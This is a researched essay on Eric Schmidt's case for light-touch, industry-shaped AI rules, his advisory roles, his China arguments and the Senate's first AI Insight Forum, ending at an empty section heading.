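# Eric Schmidt's case for light-touch AI rules and the Senate's first AI Insight Forum

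## Who Eric Schmidt is and why the Senate held the forum

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued in testimony and interviews in 2023 that the United States had to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI) and that AI rules should draw on the knowledge of the companies building it. On September 13, 2023, he took part in the first AI Insight Forum. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened nine of these closed meetings between US senators and invited experts from September to December. Critics objected that so many of the guests were technology executives, whose own companies would have to follow any new rules.

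Schmidt's standing in Washington came mostly from seven years of advising the government on technology, first inside official bodies and then through an organization of his own. When the forum was held, he did not run one of the big AI laboratories, but he had served since 2022 on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an official body that made policy recommendations to Congress and the executive branch.

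### From Google to Washington

Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and was its chief executive and chairman until 2011, then stayed on as executive chairman and technical adviser. In March 2016, while he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, Defense Secretary Ash Carter chose him to lead a new panel of outsiders, soon known as the Defense Innovation Board. According to CHIPS's *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), a Navy outlet's copy of the Pentagon's release, the board would have up to 12 members, whom Carter and Schmidt would pick together. They would advise on areas Silicon Valley knew well, such as rapid prototyping, data analysis and cloud applications, but not on military operations or strategy.

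The board could only make recommendations, which the Defense Department was free to accept or reject. Ferdinando's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* describes one session at which members endorsed a new Pentagon career field for innovation, science and engineering, and a technology training program for senior leaders.

Congress then created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense policy act for fiscal year 2019. *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI* (Doubleday, 2019) reported that Schmidt would chair it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. (The biography for Schmidt's later House testimony, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), dates his leadership from 2018, the year of the act.) Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. The act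 required them to examine AI with regard to workforce training, ethics and the risks of military use, as well as national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, so the commission's mandate already included the idea of AI as a contest between nations before Schmidt became chair.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) influenced legislation even though it had no power to make law. Its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, included proposed statutory text, ready for a member of Congress to introduce, and proposed executive orders. Congress had already put a number of the commission's earlier recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021. As a federal advisory committee, the NSCAI also worked partly in the open. By its own count, it held five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours and released more than 2,500 pages in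 response to more than two dozen Freedom of Information Act requests.

The commission closed at the start of October 2021. On October 5 Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security. He modeled it on a project that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led, which gathered prominent thinkers to plan for the Cold War. Schmidt said at the launch that government "cannot be a passive actor, but it needs help."

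Many of SCSP's people came from the NSCAI. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became chief executive, and the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Meet the SCSP team* lists the commission's former chief of staff, general counsel and communications director among the senior staff. Work joined the board, as did Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, also former defense and security officials, and Mac Thornberry, the former House Armed Services chairman after whom Congress had named the fiscal 2021 defense act.

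The legal form and the source of the money changed. In its launch announcement, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) called itself a private foundation and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Innovation Fund, which is also a private foundation. Schmidt (2023), in *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form he signed before testifying to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, named the fund more fully as the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. He listed himself as a director of both the fund and SCSP, which he chairs, and reported no federal grants or foreign government money for himself or SCSP. The form covers only payments related to the subject of the hearing, so it is not a complete list of donors, but SCSP's parent is Schmidt's own family philanthropy.

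This affects how well SCSP's positions reflect anyone else's opinion. On the NSCAI, Schmidt needed the agreement of 14 other commissioners. SCSP has no official standing and, as a private foundation, does not have to meet in public or open its files as the commission did.

Lawmakers were nonetheless willing to hear from Schmidt, SCSP's chairman. He testified in the House twice in the first half of 2023, in March and May. The biography on file for the March hearing, U.S. Congress' *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023), gives SCSP's purpose as making recommendations to strengthen the country's "long-term competitiveness." Also in May, Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023) reported his view that the industry should take the lead on rules. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a trade-press digest of another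 outlet's reporting, said that Schumer had called him a "helpful resource" and that he had served on advisory committees under three successive administrations.

### American AI policy in the summer of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, at the end of November 2022. By the following summer, Congress had passed no general law on AI. Companies that used AI still had to follow older laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, but the measures the government had added since were mostly voluntary.

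Such policies are called light-touch rules. They rely on existing law, voluntary standards and narrow duties, without requiring broad advance approval of products. A good example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for companies.

In July the White House went further and asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the official fact sheet in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the seven that signed up: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to do security testing before release, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*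 (2023) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Some commitments also called for third-party oversight, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

The administration presented these promises as an interim step. On September 12, the day before the first forum, eight more companies joined, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action," with an executive order in preparation. A company could therefore support the July commitments without having a settled view of what should follow them.

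Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) reported a "barrage of bills" on AI in Congress by June. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch wanted a new federal commission with authority over digital platforms and AI providers, while a group in the House proposed a 20-member commission to study the subject first.

The proposal furthest from the light-touch approach came on September 8, five days before the forum. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, published a framework that would require developers to get a government license before building or releasing certain AI systems. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's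 GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and the senators were also considering enforcement powers for state attorneys general.

The plan's list of good practices overlaps a good deal with the July commitments, but a company that neglected them could lose its permission to operate, whereas under the White House's arrangement it would only be breaking a promise. Blumenthal called the plan a blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023) and hoped to have detailed legislation by the end of the year. The plan also has sections on liability for harms, exports to adversaries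 and protection of children, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which lists it as a proposal that Congress never enacted.

### Schumer's framework and the reason for the forums

On June 21, 2023, Schumer had presented his SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of principles for later legislation, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said it followed months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates.

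Innovation came first, as the "north star." The letters of SAFE stood for the conditions that Schumer thought would keep the public from turning against it:

- Security covered the use of AI by foreign adversaries and criminal groups, and also the security of workers whose jobs AI might displace.
- Accountability covered harms by companies, among them the tracking of children, bias in hiring and the use of other people's creative work without credit or pay.
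- Foundations meant democratic institutions, above all elections, which fabricated images and mass-produced messages could distort.
- Explainability meant that a user should be able to find out why a system gave one answer and not another.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer emphasized innovation but also made a case for binding rules. He argued that companies might not adopt safeguards by themselves, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so." This argument holds even if every executive means well, because a firm that spends months on testing loses ground to one that doesn't. But he left open how much the government should intervene, and his questions for Congress included whether the private sector should simply develop AI on its own. The framework could have accommodated a licensing regime or something much narrower.

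He also shared one of Schmidt's premises, warning that the Chinese Communist Party could get ahead and write the rules for AI if the United States did not set norms.

On explainability, Schumer wanted Congress to require that users get a simple account of where an answer came from, without forcing companies to publish their algorithms, which he regarded as valuable property that adversaries could exploit. Even the experts often could not say why a model had produced a given output, so he wanted companies and outside experts to work out how to provide this account. This is industry-informed regulation, in which the rules draw on the knowledge of the companies that build the technology. Whether rules are industry-informed is separate from how strict they are. Congress could, for example, write a demanding license with the help of OpenAI's engineers.

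Asking companies what the rules should say risks regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. If the largest developers persuaded Congress to make every license depend on a testing program that takes hundreds of staff, the requirement might well make models safer, but it would also benefit those developers by shutting out start-ups that could not afford it. Capture can also weaken rules. A company that tells senators a certain test is technically impossible may be right, or it may not want to run the test, and senators with no expertise of their own will have trouble telling which. Schumer acknowledged at least part of the problem in the question period after his speech, which CSIS (2023) transcribed, when he said he did not want two or three companies to dominate while everyone else was "closed out."

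Schumer chose forums because he thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow and too shallow for AI. At a hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated points. Schumer argued that Congress had decades of experience with issues like labor and health care but almost none with AI, where experts were not even sure which questions lawmakers should ask. He proposed to have developers, scientists, labor and civil rights advocates, and security specialists argue around one table and get through "years of work in a matter of months." His speech listed ten topics, from copyright and the workforce to national security and "doomsday scenarios," and the Senate eventually held nine forums.

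The AI Working Group ran the forums. Its four members were Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The even split was deliberate, since Schumer wanted to keep AI out of the usual partisan fights. The group could not approve a bill. The committees were to remain the "key drivers," and Schumer had already asked their chairs and senior minority members to look for areas where the parties could work together. The forums were meant to build understanding of AI and, if things went well, some consensus. Schumer declined to set a deadline but said to think in months, not years.

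In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said the forum's purpose was to lay a foundation for "bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass." He told the participants that the Senate needed help from people who build AI systems and from skeptics, including those in labor and civil rights groups, and he called the gathering "a very balanced group." The prominence of executives was planned. Twelve weeks earlier, at CSIS, he had said that the September meeting would bring in "some of the very leaders of the industry" to start on the big questions, with broader participation to follow.

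## Schmidt's argument before the forum: competition with China and rules shaped by industry

In the spring of 2023, Schmidt explained his view of AI policy to two House committees and several news outlets. His combined argument was that AI is central to the US contest with China, so the country must not slow down. He thought officials didn't understand the technology well enough to write good rules and that early rules tend to forbid too much, so the companies that build AI should set the first limits themselves. He did not use the term "light-touch" in these statements, and several other things he said that spring fit the argument badly.

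### AI and the contest with China

On March 8 Schmidt testified to a House subcommittee on technology. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, *Advances in AI* (2023), shows that he called China "my primary focus" and the competition in AI "a national emergency." Some of his reasons were military. He worried that machines would fight wars faster than people could make decisions, and imagined a war that was over in a millisecond. He also expected AI to transform biology, semiconductors and science in general, with trillions of dollars at stake for American firms, and he did not want Chinese values built into the technology that teaches and entertains people. He thought the United States was ahead, but "not that far ahead." Fox News' *Former Google CEO says AI at 'center' of technology competition* reported that in May he told the House committee on China that the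 technology competition was the "defining moment" among all the competitions between the two countries.

When the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked in March how to keep AI safe without stifling innovation, Schmidt answered that American scientists, companies and government would invent something close to what the country wanted. Lawmakers could then "work on the edges where you have misuse." That would leave regulators little to do, but he wanted government to do a lot in other areas, including funding basic research and making immigration easier for skilled workers. In January 2020 he had told the House science committee that the commercial sector alone would not meet most of the country's needs and that government had to steer.

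The statement he filed for the March hearing is different in tone. Schmidt (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, did not mention China, and he wrote that decisions about AI should fall to experts from many disciplines, "not just technologists." (ChatGPT wrote the second half of the document as a demonstration, which Schmidt made clear, so it is no evidence of his views.)

Schmidt told the subcommittee that Beijing had announced "a couple of years ago" that it would be the dominant force in AI by 2030. But the plan dates from 2017 and set the goal of becoming a world leader, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical article published by Transformer in May 2026. The article argues that Chinese officials treat AI more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon. China's AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its national strategy, is about spreading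 applications through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many American labs are trying to build.

This is a good objection to the idea of a race to one decisive invention, but Schmidt's case in March did not depend on that idea. A technology that strengthens a country's economy and armed forces is worth leading in even if the competition never ends. With no decisive invention for China to reach first, though, a short delay is less alarming.

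### What a pause would cost

At the end of March, Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and others signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI systems. Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He said the signatories' concerns "could be understated," since large models develop behavior that nobody understands, and he feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released products without knowing what they were doing. He wanted everybody to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails, and in the meantime favored letting the industry "try to get its act together."

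An American pause would help China only if Chinese labs kept advancing during it. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) gave reasons to doubt that they would. Chinese researchers told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese labs also depended heavily on research published abroad and on American chips. The essay counts 17 Chinese models built with Nvidia's processors and only three built with Chinese ones. It compares China to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of the leaders, who slows down when they do. If the essay was right, a pause would have slowed both countries and left the gap between them about the same.

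Their broader forecast of no Chinese surge turned out badly. Sheehan (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model good enough to knock hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. Schmidt had judged China's ability to compete better than they had. Nobody paused for six months, so we can't know whether doing so would have made a difference.

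Regulation, unlike a pause, can let AI development continue. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, for instance, a company could keep developing models as long as it met the conditions of its license. Schmidt therefore also needed to claim that ordinary rules slow a country down enough to matter.

Schmidt usually cited Europe as evidence. In March he gave the House subcommittee what he called his "cynical answer," that Europe would lead in regulation and "therefore, not lead in anything else." But at an MIT policy event in 2022 he had explained Europe's weakness differently. Walsh, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the challenges of regulating AI*, reports that Schmidt praised Europe's long-term spending on physics and called its failure to invest in AI on the same scale "a huge mistake." If Europe fell behind for lack of investment, its record is weak evidence about the effect of its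 rules.

### China's own rules

China is a better test, because it regulated AI early and kept competing. Toner, Xiao and Ding quote Schmidt as saying in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." By 2023 this was wrong. Chinese rules in force since January required providers of generative AI to "dispel rumors" that spread through their products, and a stricter regulation took effect in August.

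According to Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the August rules require companies to register their models with the government and test them extensively before releasing them to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and a model has to answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly." Companies must screen their training data in a similar way. For public chatbots, this closely resembles licensing, and Sheehan considers it far more burdensome than any American proposal under serious discussion in 2026.

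China's rules slowed companies down. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. China's developers still largely caught up. Sheehan attributes this mostly to capital, research talent and computing power, which he thinks matter much more than policy, and he explains the later American recovery the same way. He does not claim that regulation helped China, and one country's history can't show how fast its firms would have moved without the rules. But if months of compulsory testing for political correctness did not stop China from catching up, it's hard to believe that lighter duties would have made the United States fall behind. The United States lost much of its lead while federal action was, as Taipei Times (2024) observed in a comparison of the two countries, starkly absent.

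The best defense of Schmidt is that Chinese regulators care mainly about what chatbots tell the public. A firm that builds AI for factories can avoid much of the regulatory burden, whereas an American license for general-purpose models might apply to the research itself. Chinese regulators also dropped some of the most daunting requirements after hearing from the industry, according to Taipei Times, and they often left details to technical standards that companies helped to shape. This supports Schmidt's case for industry involvement, since the rules seem to have become more workable because officials listened to companies. But the rules under negotiation were binding, and officials kept the power to refuse a release.

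By mid-2023 Schmidt no longer described China as a country without AI rules. A few weeks after his May testimony, he spoke at an event that SCSP held with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank. In the transcript, FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, he complains that China's AI law let the authorities arrest people for acting against the spirit of the Communist Party, without defining what that meant. He also said that the European Union's draft AI Act would prohibit open-source AI, and concluded that "everybody is screwing it up." But if China's rules were as arbitrary as he said, they burdened Chinese firms too, and American rules were less likely to give China an advantage.

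### Who knows enough to write the rules

Schmidt made his best-known remarks on regulation on NBC's *Meet the Press* on May 14. "There's no one in the government who could get it right," he said, as quoted in Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*. He wanted "the current companies" to define reasonable boundaries. In the same interview, which Hetzner also covered, he objected that premature regulation is "always written in a restrictive way" and said he would rather have the main companies agree among themselves to avoid a race to the bottom. He did want guardrails on "the worst behaviors" and international agreement on what those were.

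Schmidt was less hostile to government than these quotations suggest. Two days later, on CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023), he said that the industry needed some self-reflection and that government "needs to be a bit more aggressive." He was promoting an article he had co-written on AI and social media that called for platforms to authenticate their users, mark AI-generated material and sometimes accept liability for what they carried. He said "the government will have to regulate this" if the platforms did not police manipulative content.

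So he was asking for binding law on social media and voluntary limits on the development of AI models. This had some logic, because people already knew what harm social media did, and he believed the remedies existed, but nobody could say what the next AI model would be able to do. At the FDD event he advised more generally that people identify an actual problem first and then work on solving it. He had chosen to focus on extreme risk, which he defined as the ability to harm more than 10,000 people, and existential risk. He thought AI might pose such dangers in the future but did not yet.

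Schmidt was right that the expertise was mainly in industry. *Regulating Under Uncertainty*, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's survey of proposals for governing generative AI, also places most of it in the private sector and warns that governments often lack what they need to design and enforce new rules. The survey adds that legislators who are too cautious about acting at the start may miss the chance to steer the industry away from foreseeable harms.

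But a shortage of experts in government is also a reason to hire some, and Schmidt said so himself whenever he was discussing government rather than regulation. In March he told the House subcommittee that the biggest omission since the NSCAI's report was the failure to reform how government hires and promotes technical people. He proposed a civilian academy that would train students in technology in return for public service. At the FDD event he said that plenty of skilled people wanted to serve, but that the government had not created the right jobs for them, took a year to grant a security clearance and then wouldn't give them a raise. Congress can fix problems like these, so they may justify a few years of caution but not leaving the decisions to companies permanently.

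Officials can also learn by regulating. When China's internet regulators began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, they understood the technology only crudely, according to Sheehan. After years of designing tests and reviewing the results, they understood it much better and enforced the rules more sensibly. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT computer scientist who testified beside Schmidt in March, was also wary of rushed rules, but he wanted government to begin by asking companies what their algorithms were for and how anyone would know whether they had achieved that purpose. He said he would be "extremely worried" if government kept leaving AI to the big technology companies.

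The weakest part of Schmidt's position is its reliance on agreement among companies. At the 2022 MIT event, he had asked how anyone would get chief executives who are "driven by revenue" to "agree on anything." His fear in 2023 of a race to the bottom makes that question even more pressing. Schumer had raised the same problem in June as a reason for binding rules.

The leading developers were not asking Congress to leave regulation to them, either. *How three tech insiders view AI regulation* (Moon, 2023) contrasts Schmidt with OpenAI's leaders, who proposed an international body with the power to audit AI companies, and with Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, who wanted governments to develop policy frameworks. These companies may have hoped for rules that favored large firms, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned senators in May that regulation could slow American industry enough for China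 to move faster. Even so, lawmakers who deferred to the companies would have adopted more regulation than Schmidt seemed to want when he spoke on NBC.

### What SCSP proposed

Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, went further than he had on television. Its memo to the president and Congress on generative AI came out shortly before the full report that included it, which was scheduled for September 12, the day before the forum (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2023). The think tank's *Governance of Generative AI* said that American regulation "rightly moves slowly" and that the country should mostly adapt the agencies and powers it already had, but some of its proposals would have been binding.

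| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Support a technical standard that identifies AI-generated content | Platforms that distribute content | A federal body that Congress would choose |
| Provide information about commercial models and their training data | Companies in the AI industry | The memo names no one |
| Focus oversight on uses of AI with large benefits or harms | Companies in each sector | Existing regulators, with guidance from the White House |
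| Agree on a code of conduct for synthetic media in elections | Companies that choose to join | No one, since the code is voluntary |
| Develop common international rules through a new G20 forum | Countries that apply the rules at home | National regulators, under pressure from peer review |

SCSP also wanted regulators to have their own data science and AI experts, and it asked Congress to consider a central AI authority in the longer term to handle problems that cut across sectors. The proposed G20 forum would include China, which makes Schmidt's call for international agreement somewhat more concrete. AI companies whose models exceeded a computing-power threshold would have a voting representative there, giving the industry an unusually formal role in writing its own rules.

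SCSP's proposal went further than self-regulation, since a company could break the law by hiding where its training data came from, but it fell well short of licensing and did not call for compulsory testing before release. Many of the details, including enforcement of the training-data rule, would have depended on Congress. The staff also noted that their focus on high-consequence uses "shares the risk-based approach" of the EU's AI Act, which Schmidt had said he hoped would not take effect in its draft form.

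The possible central authority is the clearest change from what Schmidt had said four years earlier. In October 2019, when he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, he spoke at a Stanford conference on AI ethics and policy. An audience member proposed a new federal agency to critique private companies' algorithms. According to VentureBeat, Schmidt replied that he "would be careful of building any form of additional regulatory structure that's extralegal." He did not move steadily toward regulation after that. In 2022 he doubted that companies could agree on limits, in May 2023 he preferred that they try, and in September his think tank recommended a mixture of voluntary codes and legal duties. The memo is SCSP's work, not a personal statement, so it is weaker evidence of his own views.

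### Marietje Schaake's reply and Schmidt's investments

Schmidt shared the stage in 2019 with Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who had helped pass the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Schaake replied that companies that warn about stifling innovation often assume technology is more important than democracy and the rule of law. In her view, the hands-off approach had already created monopolies and thrown journalism into turmoil, and self-regulation had failed. She wanted stronger regulators, and researchers who assessed the effects of AI while developing it, so that knowledge of the harms would keep up with the technology.

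Schmidt gave his best answer in 2022, when he said that the GDPR seemed to protect consumers' data well but that the cost of complying with it stifled innovation. This is a reasonable complaint, and the failures of self-regulation don't show which rules legislators should write instead. But he had largely come to agree with Schaake about those failures. "The mistake we made 15 years ago is we didn't understand human behavior," he told CNN, explaining that social media companies maximize outrage because it brings in revenue. He did not explain why AI developers would behave better, though two of the biggest, Google and Meta, also ran some of the largest social media platforms.

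He also had money in the industry. Walsh reports that he drew attention in 2022 for not having publicly disclosed investments in several AI startups while he chaired the NSCAI, but does not report that he broke any rule. The commission recommended large increases in federal spending on AI, and an investor in AI companies could gain from that spending as well as from lenient regulation. Al-Sibai objected to Schmidt's NBC remarks on related grounds, saying that the companies he wanted to trust with regulation had a clear conflict of interest.

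The best reply is that a financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Many of the people who know AI well have money or a career in it, and Schmidt's think tank asked for duties that AI companies might not have welcomed. This reply is good enough for his claims about China, because outsiders can check them against China's laws and the performance of its models. It is less convincing for his claim that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible." If that were true, Congress would have no way to check what companies told it about the risks of their products.

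## What happened on September 13, 2023, and the dispute over the guest list

At the first AI Insight Forum, technology executives and some of their critics sat at one table in front of most of the Senate, but nearly all the senators had to listen in silence. As Miller (2023) observed in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, the public learned about the discussion only from official statements, remarks to reporters and leaks. Very little of this material concerns Schmidt.

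### How the day ran

Schumer invited all 100 senators and closed the forum to the press and the public. He said afterwards that more than 60 senators had come, and Miller puts the number above 65. Seddiq reports in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that the organizers planned two three-hour sessions, with Schumer moderating in the morning and Rounds in the afternoon. All 22 main guests would attend the first session, and some executives would send deputies to the second.

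Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, so the opening statements alone would have taken more than an hour. In the discussion that followed, the four members of the AI Working Group were scheduled to ask guided questions, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum*. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* reported that other senators could submit written questions but could not ask them aloud.

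It was therefore mostly up to the other guests to object if an executive said something doubtful, and some did. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, criticized Meta's language model in front of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They discussed this afterwards in their podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023).

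### What is known of Schmidt's part

At midday the Associated Press reported that Schmidt and Elon Musk had raised existential risks, meaning the danger that AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. That report, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), attributed this to one attendee, who stayed anonymous because of the forum's rules. The evening report, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), attributed it to "attendees." Neither article quotes Schmidt or explains what he wanted Congress to do about the risk.

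Schumer told reporters that one speaker, whom he did not name, had asked for $32 billion for "transformational innovation," his term for uses of AI that could do great good, such as curing cancer. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, a participant who ran the organization Humane Intelligence, said it was Schmidt. She was very probably right, because the NSCAI, which Schmidt chaired, had recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI outside defense, and Schmidt repeated the figure in December.

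Schumer told Axios, in *CEOs tell senators*, that AI was so complicated that "even Eric Schmidt said he doesn't understand the algorithms." He did not say when Schmidt had told him this. Schmidt may have meant only that nobody can trace how a large model arrives at an answer. But if insiders have such large gaps in their understanding, there is less reason to let them set the limits, as Schmidt had proposed in May.

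Schmidt's own account is one sentence long. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his written statement for the national security forum in December, he recalled advising Congress to approach AI by "promoting U.S.-led innovation and exploring appropriate safeguards." The official list of participants links to written statements from the later forums but to none from the first. Reporters got prepared remarks, or a preview of them, from Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman and IBM's Arvind Krishna, but there is no known text of what Schmidt said.

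None of this shows that Schmidt argued for light-touch rules at the forum. "Appropriate safeguards" could mean a voluntary standard or a license. The request for $32 billion in spending is compatible with almost any view of regulation, and fear of existential risk is more often a reason for strict rules than for loose ones. Musk raised the same danger and wanted a new federal agency. There is no report that Schmidt backed a license or an agency either. The only views from the spring that he is on record as repeating at the forum are his worry about extreme risks and his wish for more federal research money.

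Jalonick and O'Brien list staying ahead of China among the subjects that came up, but they do not connect it with any speaker either.

### What the other guests wanted

Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. "Every single person raised their hands," he said outside, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Senator Maria Cantwell remembered it the same way, while Musk recalled in Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* that "almost everyone" did. Schmidt presumably raised his hand too, but the question was too broad to reveal much, since a person could have said yes whether they wanted only to enforce existing discrimination law or to require a license for every large model.

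The guests disagreed about how to regulate AI. In prepared remarks that IBM previewed for Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), Krishna called for regulating the risks of AI, not the algorithms, and for holding those who create and deploy it accountable. He opposed licensing because it "would inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents." Microsoft had endorsed licensing. Schumer said after the forum that no consensus on it had emerged.

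Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shared Krishna's worry that licenses would favor the biggest firms, even though he wanted strong protections. He told The Daily Beast that the government can license a drug because the drug has a specific purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, so a regulator can't test it against every use that people will find for it. This objection is stronger against a single approval before release than against rules for particular uses, such as hiring or lending.

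Musk, by contrast, told reporters that there should be "perhaps a Department of AI," according to OODA Loop, and compared it to the agencies that oversee aviation and the securities markets. He thought Congress was not yet ready to regulate, though, and expected a group to study the technology first, then propose rules and hear the industry's objections. Other guests preferred to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the anonymous attendee who spoke to the Associated Press noticed broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems.

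Other executives made the clearest statements of something like Schmidt's argument. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) quotes Zuckerberg's prepared remarks that it was "better that the standard is set by American companies" working with the government. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, planned to tell senators to examine existing laws before passing new ones, according to a source close to the company. If anyone made the case for light-touch rules that day, the evidence is stronger for these two than for Schmidt.

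Schumer left the forum unconvinced that companies could regulate themselves. Some had said there that they would adopt safeguards on their own, and many had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. He answered that "rogue companies" would refuse and push the others to lower their standards, so only government could put guardrails in place. Schmidt had shared this worry in May but hoped the main companies would settle the matter among themselves.

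### Counting the room

The Daily Beast counted 13 technology CEOs among 22 attendees, or 59 percent, and linked to a list that a reporter had posted two weeks before the forum. The official list, which the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published with its roadmap in May 2024, has 31 names, nine more than the Daily Beast counted. That matches the number of guests, including Kent Walker of Google and Ylli Bajraktari of SCSP, who shared an organization with a more senior or better-known guest.

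| Group | All 31 names | Without the nine deputies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies, including Bill Gates | 16 | 11 |
| Trade associations | 3 | 2 |
| SCSP | 2 | 1 |
| Center for Humane Technology | 2 | 1 |
| Unions | 3 | 3 |
| Civil rights groups | 3 | 2 |
| Independent researchers | 2 | 2 |

By this count, The Daily Beast's figure is too high, unless the guest list changed. Eleven of the 22 main guests came from technology companies, and only nine of them were running one at the time. Gates had stepped down as Microsoft's chief executive years earlier, and Jack Clark was a cofounder of Anthropic, not its chief executive.

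Technology companies' share of the guests depends on how Schmidt is classified. They supplied 11 of the 22 main guests if he counts as a think-tank chair, and 12, a majority, if he counts as a technology executive. On the full list, their share is 52 percent if he is not counted with them, 55 percent if he is, and 58 percent if Bajraktari is too.

The Senate listed Schmidt as chair of SCSP, and he did not head a company that AI rules would have covered. But his family's philanthropy backed SCSP, and he said in his December statement that he was an investor in companies that make AI models. He therefore belongs with the executives among those who stood to gain from lenient rules.

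Of the 31 guests at the first forum, 18 came from technology companies or SCSP and 13 did not, although three of those 13 represented film studios and aerospace firms. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, later incorrectly described the guests as tech executives only. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the combined net worth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the wider public.

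### The closed doors

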